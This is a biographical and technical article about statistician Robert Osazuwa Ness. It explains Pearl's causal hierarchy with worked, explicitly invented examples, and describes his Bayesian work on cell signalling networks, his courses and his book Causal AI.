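# Robert Osazuwa Ness: career, teaching and research in causal AI

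## Career and the ideas behind the work

Robert Osazuwa Ness is a statistician who works on causal reasoning in artificial intelligence, which concerns how a computer system can work out what an action would cause, as opposed to which things usually occur together. Ness is a senior researcher in the AI Interaction and Learning group at Microsoft Research. Part of the work there concerns the assumptions an AI system needs in order to reason about actions and what might have happened instead. The rest concerns statistical methods for training, testing and controlling AI agents. Ness came to this field through Chinese, development economics and cell biology.

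### From Tibet to a statistics doctorate

Ness became fluent in Mandarin and moved to Tibet to do fieldwork in development economics before graduate study at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS), according to *Robert Ness*, a guest profile from the machine learning podcast TWIML. The profile gives no dates.

The vita at the end of Ness's 2016 dissertation, *Bayesian causal inference of cell signal transduction from proteomics experiments*, lists an economics degree from the University of Pittsburgh, a 2005 internship at the computer maker Lenovo and a 2007 graduate certificate from the Hopkins-Nanjing Center, which SAIS runs in China with Nanjing University. The vita gives 2000 as the year of the Pittsburgh degree, but this is probably a misprint, because it lists his undergraduate Boren award, a US government grant for language study abroad, under 2004. From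 2007 to 2009 Ness was managing director of Jobdou, a recruitment firm. He then spent a year as policy coordinator at USITO, a trade association for American technology companies in China.

Ness then turned to statistics, starting at Purdue University in Indiana in 2010 and earning a master's degree in 2013. During these studies, Ness also did a research stay at the Qatar Computing Research Institute in Doha and an internship in the computational biology group at Thomson Reuters. Purdue's statistics department let Ness do part of the research away from campus, and for the last part, from 2015 to 2016, Ness worked as a research technician at Northeastern University in Boston. Ness received the doctorate in December 2016 for a thesis on learning how the proteins in a cell pass signals to one another.

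In Causal Bandits Podcast's *Causal Models, Biology, Generative AI & RL* (2024), Ness gave two reasons for choosing to study cells. The first was practical, as Ness wanted to work with a particular professor whose field was the statistics of protein measurement. Ness had also considered financial engineering for some time, but felt that markets "lacked a certain type of anchor in reality". A model of a cell is also only an approximation, but it approximates a real mechanism. This is useful for causal work because, where biologists already know a pathway, a statistician can compare the graph an algorithm has learned with the known one and count the errors.

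### Gamalon and Microsoft

After Purdue, Ness worked as a research engineer at several AI start-ups. His public profiles name only Gamalon, which launched publicly in February 2017 with two machine learning products. Its method, Bayesian program synthesis, is a form of probabilistic programming, in which a programmer writes a statistical model as a program with some uncertain quantities, and general software works out what the data imply about them. Bayesian methods start from prior beliefs and revise them as data come in. The Christian Science Monitor's *Startup pairs man with machine to crack the 'black box'* illustrated this with weather. The yearly share of rainy days is a poor forecast for a New England winter, when anyone who knows the region expects snow, and a Bayesian model can include that knowledge.

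Gamalon added a system that built and adjusted such programs by itself. The approach was attractive because prior knowledge can make up for a lack of data, an idea Ness had applied to proteins in the thesis. Engadget's *AI is learning to speed read* (2017) reported Gamalon's example, in which a system that has seen one very short chair and one very tall one should conclude that chairs come in the sizes between. The company claimed that its approach learned 100 times faster than conventional deep learning and gave more accurate results, according to Feldman's *Startup unveils machine learning products based on novel approach to AI* (2017). Its first application converted a paragraph of free text into a structured database row, according to TWIML's *The Power Of Probabilistic Programming with Ben Vigoda* (2017), an interview with the founder. The US defence research agency DARPA helped to fund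 the firm.

Ness was a machine learning research engineer at Gamalon by January 2020, when TWIML's podcast episode *Causality 101 with Robert Ness* (2020) introduced him with that title. Public profiles do not describe which parts of Gamalon's system he built. Another podcast, TalkRL, also listed his teaching at Northeastern and his own school, Altdeep.

Ness joined Microsoft between January 2020 and June 2022, but no public source gives the exact date. A conference-site profile, *Robert Ness*, which Ness registered in late December 2020, lists Altdeep as the affiliation, but this is weak evidence because Ness could have edited it later. The earliest firm evidence of the move is *Do-calculus enables estimation of causal effects in partially observed biomolecular pathways*, by Mohammad-Taheri, Zucker and colleagues (2022), which a journal published on 27 June 2022. It lists Ness as a co-author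 at Microsoft Research in Redmond, Washington.

### One vaccine, three kinds of question

Nearly all of Ness's work, on cells and on AI models alike, rests on a small set of ideas that the computer scientist Judea Pearl did most to develop. Ness often explains them with a vaccine, as in Super Data Science Podcast's *Causal AI, with Dr. Robert Usazuwa Ness* (2025). The example is easier to follow with numbers, so suppose that a town of 2,000 people has been through an epidemic, and that its (invented) health records look like this:

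| | Vaccinated | Not vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Older residents | 160 of 800 fell ill (20%) | 80 of 200 fell ill (40%) |
| Younger residents | 10 of 200 fell ill (5%) | 80 of 800 fell ill (10%) |
| Everyone | 170 of 1,000 fell ill (17%) | 160 of 1,000 fell ill (16%) |

Pearl's causal hierarchy sorts questions about such a town into three levels. The first, association, includes the question of how likely a vaccinated resident is to have fallen ill. The answer, in the bottom row, is 17%, against 16% for unvaccinated residents. These figures describe the town correctly but are a terrible guide to whether to get the vaccine, because within each age group the vaccinated fell ill half as often as the unvaccinated.

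Age distorts the comparison. Older residents were more likely to get the vaccine, so the vaccinated group is mostly old, and they were also more likely to get ill. Age is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. A causal graph shows this in a diagram where each arrow runs from a cause to its direct effect and no path loops back. Here, arrows run from age to vaccine, from age to illness, and from vaccine to illness.

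The same diagram can also serve as a Bayesian network, a graph that encodes a joint probability distribution. It splits the probability of any combination of facts about a resident into pieces, one for each variable given the variables that point to it:

P(age, vaccine, illness) = P(age) × P(vaccine | age) × P(illness | age, vaccine)

The bar means "given". Nothing in this equation is causal yet. *CausalTrail*, a paper on software for such networks, points out that several networks with differently directed arrows can often represent the same distribution. Reversing the arrow between vaccine and illness, so that illness "caused" vaccination, would fit the town's records equally well. A Bayesian network becomes a causal model when someone reads its arrows as causes. The grounds for doing so have to come from outside the table, in this case from knowing that the injections came before the epidemic.

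Reading the arrows as causes opens the second level, intervention. The question is now what would happen if the town gave everybody the vaccine. Pearl writes this as do(vaccine = yes), to keep it apart from merely observing who had it. An intervention sets the variable from outside, so age no longer has any say in who gets the injection. On the graph, the arrow from age to vaccine disappears. In the equation, the middle piece drops out, and what remains is an average over the two age groups, each weighted by its share of the whole town:

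P(ill | do(vaccine = yes)) = 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5% = 12.5%

P(ill | do(vaccine = no)) = 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%

So the vaccine halves the risk. The 17% in the table is an average of the same two group rates, 20% and 5%, but weighted 0.8 and 0.2 to match the age mix of the people who got vaccinated.

A randomised trial also gives 12.5% and 25%. A coin toss decides who gets the injection, which removes the arrow from age to vaccine even if nobody has thought of age. Ness calls such trials the gold standard for this reason. A causal model lets an analyst simulate the trial when running it would be too expensive or unethical, but the analyst must supply assumptions that the coin toss makes unnecessary, and the simulated trial will be wrong if the graph is wrong.

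Ness is also unusually willing to grant that the first level is often good enough. On Causal Bandits Podcast, Ness pointed out that observing and intervening can give different numbers and still lead to the same decision. Suppose that 60% of the older residents and 40% of the younger ones had been vaccinated, with the same risks as before. The raw records would then show illness in 14% of the vaccinated and 22% of the others. Neither figure accurately estimates the vaccine's effect, but a mayor who trusted them would still be right to keep the programme. In the town as first described, a mayor who trusted the raw records would wrongly cancel it. Ness complains that causal researchers too often stop at a toy case where the two answers differ, such as this town, and do not look for a practical case where the difference matters.

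### When the data can answer

The calculation above worked because the records included age. Without age, the analyst would have only the bottom row of the table and no way to get from it to 12.5% and 25%. Records from a million more residents would only make the misleading estimates of 17% and 16% more precise.

Identification, which comes before estimation, means showing that the assumptions and the measured variables suffice to answer a causal question. In simple graphs an analyst can do this by eye. For harder ones, Pearl's do-calculus provides rules for turning expressions that contain do() into expressions that contain only observable quantities, and software can apply these rules automatically. The hard cases are mostly those with hidden common causes, which real data normally have. Models are usually required to include every common cause of any two of their variables, a requirement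 that *An Efficient Algorithm for Computing Interventional Distributions in Latent Variable Causal Models* (2012) describes as often unreasonable in practice.

Ness likes to tell students that "causal inference doesn't care about what data you're stuck with". If identification fails, the analyst needs a different variable or a further assumption. Ness mentions two kinds of variable that can help, instruments and mediators. In the town example, an instrument would be something that affects who gets the vaccine and has no other connection with illness. If the clinic had drawn lots for its appointments, the lottery would be an instrument because it would partly randomize who got vaccinated, although estimating the average effect for the whole town would take further assumptions. A mediator is a variable on the path from cause to effect. If the vaccine protects only through antibodies, and age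 affects antibody levels only through vaccination, if at all, then measuring antibodies would identify the vaccine's effect even with age unrecorded. The second condition is doubtful for a real vaccine, since older people tend to respond less strongly.

Adjusting for more variables can also make an estimate worse. An analyst who adjusted for age and then compared only people with equal antibody levels would find that the vaccine did nothing, because the vaccine works by raising those levels. *Optimal adjustment sets for causal query estimation in partially observed biomolecular networks* gives the same warning about networks of proteins and genes, where using every available variable can add bias.

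### What would have happened

The third level of the hierarchy concerns counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened in an observed case had something been different. An example is whether an older resident who skipped the vaccine and fell ill would have stayed well with it. Ness describes this as the second-level question with two more facts to take into account, that the person did not have the vaccine and that the person did get ill. These facts make the problem harder because the first contradicts the situation one is asked to imagine.

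A causal graph alone is not enough to answer this question. It requires a structural causal model, which adds to the graph a function for each variable that sets its value from its causes and a random term. For illness, the random term could be a hidden number for each resident, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, that represents everything about the person's luck and constitution that the records leave out. An older resident without the vaccine falls ill if the number is below 0.40, and one with the vaccine if it is below 0.20, which reproduces the table.

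The calculation then has three steps. The first is to infer that the hidden number is below 0.40, because the person was unvaccinated and fell ill. The second is to change the vaccine to "yes" and keep the hidden number the same, because it is still the same person. The third is to work out the result with the vaccine. Illness now requires a number below 0.20, which holds for half of the remaining range, so the chance that the vaccine would have kept this person well is 50%. For an older resident about whom nothing else is known, the chance of staying well with the vaccine is 80%. The figure for the sick person is lower because falling ill was evidence of being susceptible.

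A different structural causal model would fit the town just as well. In it, each resident has two unrelated hidden numbers, one that decides the outcome with the vaccine and one that decides it without. The graph, every figure in the table and the results of even a perfect randomised trial would be the same. But the counterfactual answer would change to 80%, because falling ill without the vaccine is now unrelated to how the person would have done with it.

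The two models differ on whether the vaccine ever makes a person ill who would otherwise have stayed well, which no one can observe. It never does in the first model, but it does for 12% of the older residents in the second. If we allow any pattern of harm and benefit that fits the records, the answer for our sick resident could be anywhere from 50% to 100%. Ruling out harm narrows it to exactly 50%. The assumption that a cause pushes its effect in only one direction is called monotonicity. On the Super Data Science Podcast, Ness used it as the example of what a counterfactual question may require beyond the graph. A listener had objected that causal modelling seems to require knowing the answer before running the analysis. Ness replied that it requires assumptions about how the data came about, and that some questions need more assumptions than others.

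## Statistical methods for cell signalling networks

A cell senses and responds to its surroundings through a signalling network, a set of proteins that switch one another on and off. Errors in these networks play a part in some cancers and autoimmune diseases, so biologists want to predict how blocking one protein would affect the rest. Instruments can now measure these proteins in thousands of single cells. One method, flow cytometry, tags the active proteins with fluorescent antibodies and records how brightly each cell glows. The preparation chemically fixes the cells, so the data show each cell at only one moment.

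Ness's dissertation is about inferring a causal graph from such snapshots. Its three parts deal with which proteins are connected, which way the arrows point, and how strong each effect is. Purdue's record lists Hyonho Chun as committee chair and Olga Vitek as co-chair, but Ness calls Vitek "my advisor" in the acknowledgements. Vitek later co-authored all of Ness's own papers discussed below. The acknowledgements also thank Karen Sachs as a collaborator and mentor. Sachs had worked on the same problem in an MIT doctorate, *Bayesian network models of biological signaling pathways* (2006).

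### Finding the connections

Ness's standard example is a chain of three proteins in which Raf activates Mek and Mek activates Erk. Raf and Erk correlate strongly although neither acts directly on the other. The correlation disappears among samples with the same level of Mek, so an algorithm can infer that no arrow joins Raf and Erk. It keeps the links Raf–Mek and Mek–Erk, but correlations alone cannot show their direction. When an inhibitor blocks Mek's action, Erk activity drops and Raf does not change, so Mek must act on Erk, and Raf on Mek.

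The first part of the dissertation, which Ness also published with Sachs and Vitek in 2016, examines how measuring more proteins affects this procedure. Ness simulated proteins in groups of three, like Raf, Mek and Erk, and compared experiments on 60 proteins with experiments on 6,000. The larger experiments produced stronger chance correlations, even when all the extra proteins belonged to real groups.

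Ness then ran the link-removing algorithm on 60 and on 99 proteins. Adding 39 irrelevant proteins led to more false links and fewer correct ones. Raising the number of samples from 60 to 100 helped the algorithm find more correct links, but it also found more false ones, because stronger statistical tests let it search more combinations. The number of false links levelled off only with tens of thousands of samples. Ness advised measuring fewer proteins, chosen because they probably interact, in more samples. Thousands of cells from one person do not count as thousands of samples if the aim is to learn about people in general.

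### Choosing the next experiment

Inhibitor experiments are expensive, and there are many to choose from. *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design* notes that there are as many possible single-gene knockdowns as genes, and that the number of possible double knockdowns grows with the square of the number of genes. In active learning, an algorithm chooses which data to collect next. The second part of the dissertation applies this method to signalling. It became *A Bayesian Active Learning Experimental Design for Inferring Signaling Networks* (Ness, Sachs and colleagues, 2017), a paper at the computational biology conference RECOMB 2017.

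If the directions of the arrows between the three proteins (X, Y and Z) are unknown, three graphs fit the correlations equally well. The fourth possibility, X→Y←Z, does not fit them, because X and Z would then be uncorrelated. The table lists what would change under each graph if a laboratory intervened on one protein.

| True graph | Intervene on X | Intervene on Y | Intervene on Z |
|---|---|---|---|
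| X→Y→Z | Y and Z | Z | nothing |
| X←Y←Z | nothing | X | X and Y |
| X←Y→Z | nothing | X and Z | nothing |

Intervening on Y has a different result under each graph, so one noiseless experiment settles the matter. If the graphs are equally likely beforehand, the experiment yields log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits of information. Intervening on X only separates the first graph from the other two, which yields 0.92 bits:

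(1/3) × log₂ 3 + (2/3) × log₂ 1.5 = 0.92

Ness's rule scores an intervention by the number of arrows it orients instead of by bits. Intervening on Y orients both arrows whichever graph is true. Intervening on X orients both arrows if the first graph is true, but otherwise only the one between X and Y. That averages 1.33 arrows, so Y is the better choice by both measures.

A real network has far more candidate graphs, and they are not equally likely. The method therefore uses background knowledge to give each pair of proteins two probabilities, one that a link exists and one that it points a given way. If a database of known pathways contains a link in that direction, both are close to 1. If nothing is known, the two directions are equally likely and the link gets a probability of 1/2 + 1/(2(n − 1)) in a network of n proteins, or 0.55 for 11 proteins. Biologists already think in terms of pathways,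 so this is easier for them than the earlier Bayesian methods that required them to order all the proteins from upstream to downstream.

Older measurements made without targeted interventions then update these beliefs by Bayes' rule. There are too many possible graphs to list, so the program draws a sample, 500 in the tests, and gives more weight to those that fit better. It then scores every protein v that the laboratory could target. If S is the batch of interventions chosen so far, and G is a candidate graph, the score is

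expected gain(v) = Σ P(G | old data) × [arrows oriented by S and v − arrows oriented by S]

where the sum runs over the sampled graphs. The number of arrows an intervention would orient depends only on the graph and the target, so the program can work this out before anyone enters the laboratory. It adds the protein with the highest score to the batch and recalculates.

It stops when the best remaining intervention is too unlikely to orient another arrow. In the example this happens after Y, because no arrows are left to orient. The laboratory then runs the whole batch, and the results can serve as old data for another round.

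The program's use of background knowledge looks crude. It treats an arrow's direction as settled if that knowledge favours either direction at all, so a 55% guess counts the same as near certainty, and checking the arrow adds nothing to the score.

### How well the choices worked

Ness tested the method on two networks whose structure biologists broadly agree on. One came from DREAM4, a public contest in network inference, and had 17 proteins but only 25 samples from a liver cancer cell line. The dataset was too small to hold any samples back, so Ness simulated the results of the interventions from a model fitted to the same data and the accepted network. Without background knowledge, active learning did about as well as picking interventions at random. When Ness added the fact that four of the proteins are receptors, which sit at the top of the network, the method needed an average of six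 interventions instead of nine to find more than 35% of the true arrows.

The other test used real measurements of 11 molecules in human T cells, which Sachs and colleagues had published in 2005. The method started with data from 11,672 cells measured without targeted interventions and could choose among five interventions whose results already existed. Given four known arrows, it needed three interventions on average to find 75% of the true ones, compared with five without that knowledge. It also left two of the five candidates, Mek and Akt, out of the batch. Without background knowledge, it again found no more true arrows than choosing interventions at random, although its overall error was lower for the first three interventions.

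So the savings depended heavily on prior knowledge. Neither test tried random choice with the same prior knowledge, so it is unclear how much the selection rule itself contributed. Ness attributed the weak results without prior knowledge to the extra data from each new experiment, which he said helps detect links wherever the intervention falls and outweighed the benefit of a well-chosen target.

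The method also assumes that inhibitors hit only their targets, which is often untrue, and that the network has no loops, although real signalling has many. Ness suggested careful timing as a partial remedy for the loops, because signals take seconds or minutes to pass, while feedback that requires a cell to make new proteins takes minutes or hours.

Ness and colleagues believed their active learning method was the first for signalling networks. A year earlier, *Reconstructing Causal Biological Networks through Active Learning* (Cho, Berger and Peng, 2016) had presented an active learning method for gene networks that chose experiments by an information measure. *Efficient structure learning of gene regulatory networks with Bayesian active learning* (Sándor and Antal, 2025) proposed a rule for choosing experiments based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty, over classes of graphs that the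 data cannot distinguish.

### Reaction rates from snapshots

The third part of the dissertation takes the graph as known and estimates the strength of each arrow. Statisticians usually choose a convenient formula for this, such as a straight line with random scatter, whose parameters mean nothing to a biochemist. Ness derived one from the chemistry. Suppose that protein X activates protein Y at rate v, and that Y switches itself off at rate α. Once the two processes balance, the active share of Y is

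active Y / total Y = βX / (1 + βX), where β = v/α

A snapshot gives the ratio between v and α but not their separate values, because doubling both would leave the balance unchanged. In simulations of the Raf–Mek–Erk chain, the estimates of β centred on the true values. Ness then combined the snapshots with three simulated time courses, which contain information about speed, and estimated the separate rates more precisely than from the time courses alone.

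On real data from mouse T cells, the model fitted one pair of proteins about as well as an ordinary S-shaped curve did. The estimate of β was 4.72, with a 95% credible interval from 3.25 to 6.22. This estimate can be read as a ratio of reaction rates only if one knows how the instrument's readings convert into numbers of molecules, which is usually unknown. The formula also requires a steady state, which rules out networks that oscillate.

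### Counterfactuals for a cell

While at Gamalon, Ness returned to these equations in a paper for the machine learning conference NeurIPS, *Integrating Markov processes with structural causal modeling enables counterfactual inference* (Ness, Paneri and Vitek, 2019). The paper starts from the Markov process model, a kind of simulation that biologists already use, which treats each reaction as a random event whose probability depends only on the current state of the cell. Such a model can predict the effect of a drug, but it has no procedure for working out what would have happened in a cell already observed. A structural causal model has one, but several such models can fit the same data and give different answers, as with the sick resident in the vaccine example.

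Ness and his co-authors derived the structural causal model from the reaction rates. They first solved for the equilibrium of the reactions, which gives the probability that each molecule of a protein is active. They then wrote the number of active molecules as a function of that probability and a random term. A monotonicity assumption, like the one in the vaccine example, narrows the choice of function.

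Their introductory example has 100 molecules each of X₁, which activates Y, and X₂, which deactivates it. Someone observes 34 active molecules of X₁, 45 of X₂ and 56 of Y, and asks what Y would have been with X₁ at 50. If we assume for illustration that activation is twice as fast as deactivation, the model predicts that 2 × 34 / (2 × 34 + 45), or 60%, of Y will be active. The observed 56 is 0.85 standard deviations below that. With X₁ at 50, the model predicts 69 active molecules, and applying the same deviation lowers this to 65. A new simulation that ignored the observation would have predicted 69.

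To check such answers, Ness and colleagues simulated pairs of cells with identical random numbers, one with the intervention and one without. The model's estimated effects centred on the simulated ones in both the Raf–Mek–Erk chain and a larger growth-factor network. The team then gave the model a wrong value for one reaction rate and repeated the test 50 times. In the chain, the counterfactual estimate was off by 0.343 molecules on average, compared with 1.03 for direct simulation from the same wrong model. In the larger network, the errors were 7.563 and 92.55 respectively.

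This comparison favours the counterfactual method because, unlike the direct simulation, it could use an observation from the correct system. But that ability is also the practical reason to use the method, since biologists often have data from a cell and an imperfect model of it.

All of this evidence came from simulations, and the method covers only systems at equilibrium with simple reaction laws and no loops. In the paper's published NeurIPS reviews (2019), one reviewer called the assumption that active molecules follow a binomial distribution "quite restrictive" and found the benefit unclear. A more cautious approach is to report every answer the data allow. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) does this for step-by-step decision problems by calculating the lowest and highest possible counterfactual probabilities.

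### Proteins that nobody measured

The methods described so far work best when the laboratory has measured every relevant protein, which is rarely possible. There may be no antibody for a protein, or biologists may know that something regulates an enzyme without knowing what. A statistician can include such hidden variables in a model, but often many settings of those variables fit the data equally well. Some researchers therefore doubted that these models could estimate causal effects.

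In the 2022 paper, Sara Mohammad-Taheri, Ness and their co-authors, including Vitek and Sachs, argue that this ambiguity is harmless if the effect is identifiable. In that case, all models that have the same pattern of arrows and hidden common causes, and give the same distribution for the measured variables, also give the same effect, so it does not matter which of them the fitting procedure finds. Their algorithm first uses the do-calculus to check whether the effect is identifiable, and stops if it is not. Otherwise it simulates the intervention in a model fitted to ordinary data.

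The check matters because more data do not always correct an estimate. If a hidden regulator affects both X and Y, for example, estimates of X's effect on Y stay wrong however much data is collected. If there is also a measured mediator between X and Y, and the hidden regulator does not affect that mediator, the estimates converge on the true effect.

The team tested the algorithm on four simulated networks, including one that represented the immune overreaction in severe COVID-19, where a single fitted model estimated the effects of two drugs. The estimates approached the true values as the data grew, even when the model had the wrong number of hidden variables.

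The team also ran two tests on real data, using 278 gene expression profiles from the bacterium *E. coli*. In each, they predicted how disabling one gene would affect another and compared the prediction with experiments. The predicted ranges contained the measured values, but each test had only two measurements, which were nearly identical, so a vague prediction could also have passed.

The mathematical guarantee also requires a correct graph. The graph may have the wrong number of hidden variables, but it must correctly show which measured proteins they connect. If the mediator in the small example shared a hidden regulator with X and the biologist's graph omitted that regulator, the effect would still pass the identifiability check, but the estimate would be wrong.

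## Teaching and the book Causal AI

In the summer of 2019, Ness taught a graduate course on causality in machine learning at Northeastern University. Ness, Paneri and Hao (2019) wrote its *Lecture Notes for Causality in Machine Learning* as the course went along, with help from the students. Kaushal Paneri, one of the two teaching assistants, also co-authored the 2019 paper on counterfactuals for cells.

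Courses on causal inference usually take their examples from epidemiology, econometrics and clinical trials. Ness wanted examples from technology companies, where the standard tool is the A/B test, a randomised comparison of two versions of a product. According to *Causal modeling as generative ML*, a chapter of the notes, the industry was moving towards problems where such tests are complicated or impossible.

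The syllabus for the following spring, Ness's *CS 7290 Special Topics in Data Science* (2020), describes a course for good software engineers, people who run experiments at technology or retail companies, and future researchers who want to build agents "that reason like humans". Students needed two earlier courses or Ness's approval. Topics included probability on causal graphs, interventions, counterfactuals, reinforcement learning and deep models with hidden variables. Five problem sets, which mixed derivations with Python programming, counted for 40% of the grade. A group project to implement and test one of the methods counted for 35%, and attendance for 25%.

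### Altdeep and the TWIML study group

Ness taught much the same course to working professionals through Altdeep, his online school, which was selling courses by January 2020. That month, the TWIML podcast announced a study group based on its courses. TWIML's *Causal Modeling in Machine Learning* explained that most teaching material on causality was for statisticians or economists, while this course was for data scientists and machine learning engineers.

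The course had six modules. The first two covered habits of thought and Bayesian modelling, and the other four covered graphs, interventions, estimating effects from data, and counterfactuals. The first two modules cost $299 and took a month, while all six cost $1,199 and took four months. Ness held weekly sessions on Zoom, answered questions on Slack and graded the homework himself. TWIML earned a commission on sales.

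TWIML advertised another group for the summer of 2021 in *Causality & Probabilistic Modeling in Machine Learning*. That notice and TWIML's *Last Chance to Register* both quote delighted students, but they are marketing, and the sellers chose the quotations. One student's quotation is almost identical in both, except that the student "liked the workshop very much" in the first notice and "liked the course very much" in the second.

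Some of this teaching has stopped. Altdeep's *Causal Modeling in Machine Learning Workshop*, an eight-week version with one-on-one meetings, is closed for enrolment, and there is no easily found announcement of a TWIML group since 2021. Manning, the publisher of Ness's book, lists him as an adjunct professor at Northeastern, but the post is not on his Microsoft profile. The latest public syllabus for his Northeastern course is from spring 2020.

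In November 2025, Altdeep was still offering self-paced courses, including one on counterfactual algorithms for $49 and one on causal agents and reinforcement learning for $99. It also had a free minicourse on building agents that reason causally and a link to a newsletter. The references in TalkRL's *Robert Osazuwa Ness* include a Substack page and a Twitch channel, though either may no longer be active.

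Altdeep published the course repository on GitHub under the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse the material. It contains free tutorials and notebooks that mix text with runnable code. The repository's description of topics and students matches the Northeastern syllabus almost word for word.

### Why Ness wrote the book

Ness got the idea for a book from reading *The Book of Why*, Pearl's popular introduction to causality. On the Super Data Science Podcast, Ness recalled a short passage in it about a robot that wakes its owner by vacuuming and has to understand why the owner is upset. Ness wanted to go further and write the algorithms.

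In a welcome letter to early readers, printed in Manning's *Causal AI*, Ness also complained that technology companies had hired economists to work on causal questions, so newcomers met the subject as a "laundry list" of statistical and econometric methods. Learning them felt like "a Sisyphean task", even with a doctorate in statistics. Hardly anyone was connecting causal graphs with probabilistic machine learning, although both owe a great deal to Pearl's work on Bayesian networks.

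On the podcast, Ness gave a technical reason for this gap. Older generative models, which simulate how data come about, worked poorly with hidden variables such as unmeasured confounders. He said that this is "no longer an issue" with tools such as Pyro. That claim is too strong, because Ness's 2022 paper on hidden proteins guarantees a correct estimate only if the effect is identifiable, and better software does not remove that condition.

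Ness's *Causal AI* (2025) has 520 pages and is for data scientists and machine learning engineers who know Python. Manning dates it to January 2025, but the podcast's host said March. The Nile, a bookseller, lists the hardcover for 18 March, so the electronic edition probably came out first.

The early chapters cover building causal graphs and testing them against data. The middle ones cover structural causal models, interventions and counterfactuals, followed by a chapter on identification and a complete workflow for estimating effects. The book ends with chapters on decision-making and language models. On the companion page, *Causal AI Book*, Ness calls the approach "opinionated" and recommends other books to readers who want econometrics or social science.

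The chapter on interventions starts with the correlation between laptop sales and laptop bag sales, which is the same in either direction. Manning's *Interventions and causal effects* points out that if Amazon promotes laptops, it will also sell more bags, but people don't buy a laptop because they have a new bag.

Another case study shows that the direction of causation can matter even for ordinary prediction. It concerns semi-supervised learning, in which a program learns to predict Y from many examples of X, only a few of which include Y. If X causes Y, as rainfall affects a harvest, extra rainfall records add nothing about how crops respond to rain. Extra examples of X can help when Y causes X. For instance, the digit a person means to write causes the marks on the paper, so unlabelled scans contain some information about how often people write each digit.

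Ness derives this by adding a node to the graph for each variable's unknown parameters. Data on X alone can inform the parameters of Y only if the arrow runs from Y to X. This assumes that the two sets of parameters are independent, so that learning how rain varies gives no hint about crops.

Independent reviews of the book are hard to find. Ness lists praise from Pearl and from Kevin Murphy, a Google researcher who wrote a standard textbook on probabilistic machine learning, but these are promotional endorsements. Murphy writes that books on causality tend to be either theoretical or practical and that this one combines the two. Karen Sachs, who also endorsed the book, is Ness's former mentor and co-author. A sentence calling the code examples "state-of-the-art" is attributed to Pearl on Ness's Microsoft profile and, almost word for word, to Sean J. Taylor of OpenAI in O'Reilly's listing.

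### Separating causes from statistics

The book's central choice is to separate three problems that other books mix together: what to assume about causes, how to estimate a quantity from limited data, and how to make the computation work on a large scale. Ness felt that books that combine them seem to require "a whole new master's degree". In his book, readers concentrate on the causal assumptions, usually expressed as a graph, and can leave much of the rest to software.

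Ness compares this with Stan, a probabilistic programming language with a built-in algorithm for fitting models. For ordinary tables of numbers and categories, he recommends DoWhy, a Python library for causal inference to which he has contributed. PyTorch and its extension Pyro are for data such as images or video, where the causal model needs to contain neural networks. Bayesian priors belong on the statistical side. This is partly why Ness did not cover them in depth and why, when the host asked, he did not think the book should have been called "Causal Bayesian Statistics".

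This leads to a five-step workflow, which Ness often explains using the example of an online role-playing game. Players can go on side quests, which are optional missions outside the main story, and can buy virtual items with real money. The first step is to ask a question, in this case whether doing more side quests makes players spend more.

The second step is to draw the graph. Many players belong to a guild, a team whose members organise side quests together and share out purchases, so that one buys a sword and another the healing potions. Guild membership therefore affects both side quests and spending, which makes it a confounder. The graph has arrows from membership to quests, from membership to spending, and from quests to spending. The following figures are invented:

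| | Many side quests | Few side quests |
|---|---|---|
| Guild members | 80 players, $50 each | 20 players, $60 each |
| Non-members | 20 players, $20 each | 80 players, $30 each |
| All players | 100 players, $44 on average | 100 players, $36 on average |

Players who do many side quests spend $8 more overall, but $10 less when guild members and non-members are compared separately. The overall figure is higher because most of these players are in guilds, and guild members spend more regardless of how many side quests they do.

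The third step is identification. The analyst gives DoWhy the graph and the data, and the library looks for a valid formula. Here there is one, because the company has recorded guild membership:

average spending under do(quests = many) = 0.5 × $50 + 0.5 × $20 = $35

average spending under do(quests = few) = 0.5 × $60 + 0.5 × $30 = $45

The weights are the groups' shares of all players, as in the vaccine example. If guild membership were missing from the records, the company could use an instrument, such as a random invitation that works like the clinic's lottery in that example. Suppose it invites a random half of the players to side quests, and 60% of the invited do many quests, compared with 50% of the rest. If the invited spend an average of $39 and the others $40, then a rise of 10 percentage points in questing has lowered average spending by $1. Dividing −$1 by 0.10 gives the same effect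 of −$10 without any data on guilds.

A full randomised experiment would be harder because the company would have to make some players do side quests they did not want. Ness points out that this may be infeasible or give them a worse experience than other players.

Estimation comes fourth. Ness considers the causal work finished by this point, leaving "good old-fashioned stats questions" about which method is most precise or stable. One method uses the propensity score, which is the probability that a player with given characteristics does many quests. It is 80% for guild members and 20% for others. Weighting each player who does many quests by 1 divided by this probability makes the 80 members count as 100 players and the 20 non-members also count as 100, so their weighted average spending is again $35. A linear regression of spending on quests and membership also gives a fall of $10 in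 spending.

Ness suggests switching between such methods to see which gives more stable results. This is a sensible check on the statistics, but the methods all rely on the same graph, so their agreement is no evidence that the graph is right. If players first met on side quests and then formed guilds, the arrow would run from quests to membership. Membership would then be a mediator, and adjusting for it would remove part of the effect. If nothing else confounded the comparison, the raw difference of +$8 would be the correct answer. The table would be identical under either graph, so the company would have to find out whether players usually join a guild before or after they take up side quests.

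The last step, which DoWhy calls refutation, tests how much the result depends on the assumptions. Ness's examples of possible problems are a variable missing from the graph, too little data and too much reliance on linear relationships. Free time could affect both questing and spending, and an analyst could calculate how strong that influence would have to be to cancel the $10 fall. Refutation can fail to refute a wrong answer, because analysts test only for the errors they think of.

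### When a causal model changes the decision

A company that trusted the raw averages in this example would promote side quests and lose money. But inaccurate raw figures can still lead to the right decision, as in the second version of the vaccine example. Ness said on the Causal Bandits Podcast that they often do.

The game shows how strong the confounding has to be to reverse the choice. Side quests lower spending by $10 and guild members spend $30 more than others, so

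raw difference = −$10 + $30 × (guild share among players with many quests − guild share among players with few)

The shares in the table are 80% and 20%, which gives a raw difference of +$8. If they were 60% and 40%, the raw difference would be −$4. The company would underestimate the harm but would still be right not to promote side quests. The raw averages lead to the wrong decision only if the shares differ by more than about 33 percentage points, because a smaller gap produces too little confounding to outweigh the effect.

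This defence of ordinary prediction is weaker if the actions have different costs. Suppose steering people away from side quests costs $6 per player. With shares of 60% and 40%, the raw averages suggest a gain of $4, so the company would not do it, although the true gain is $10. To use the raw averages safely, the company would need to know that the error is too small to move the estimated gain from one side of $6 to the other.

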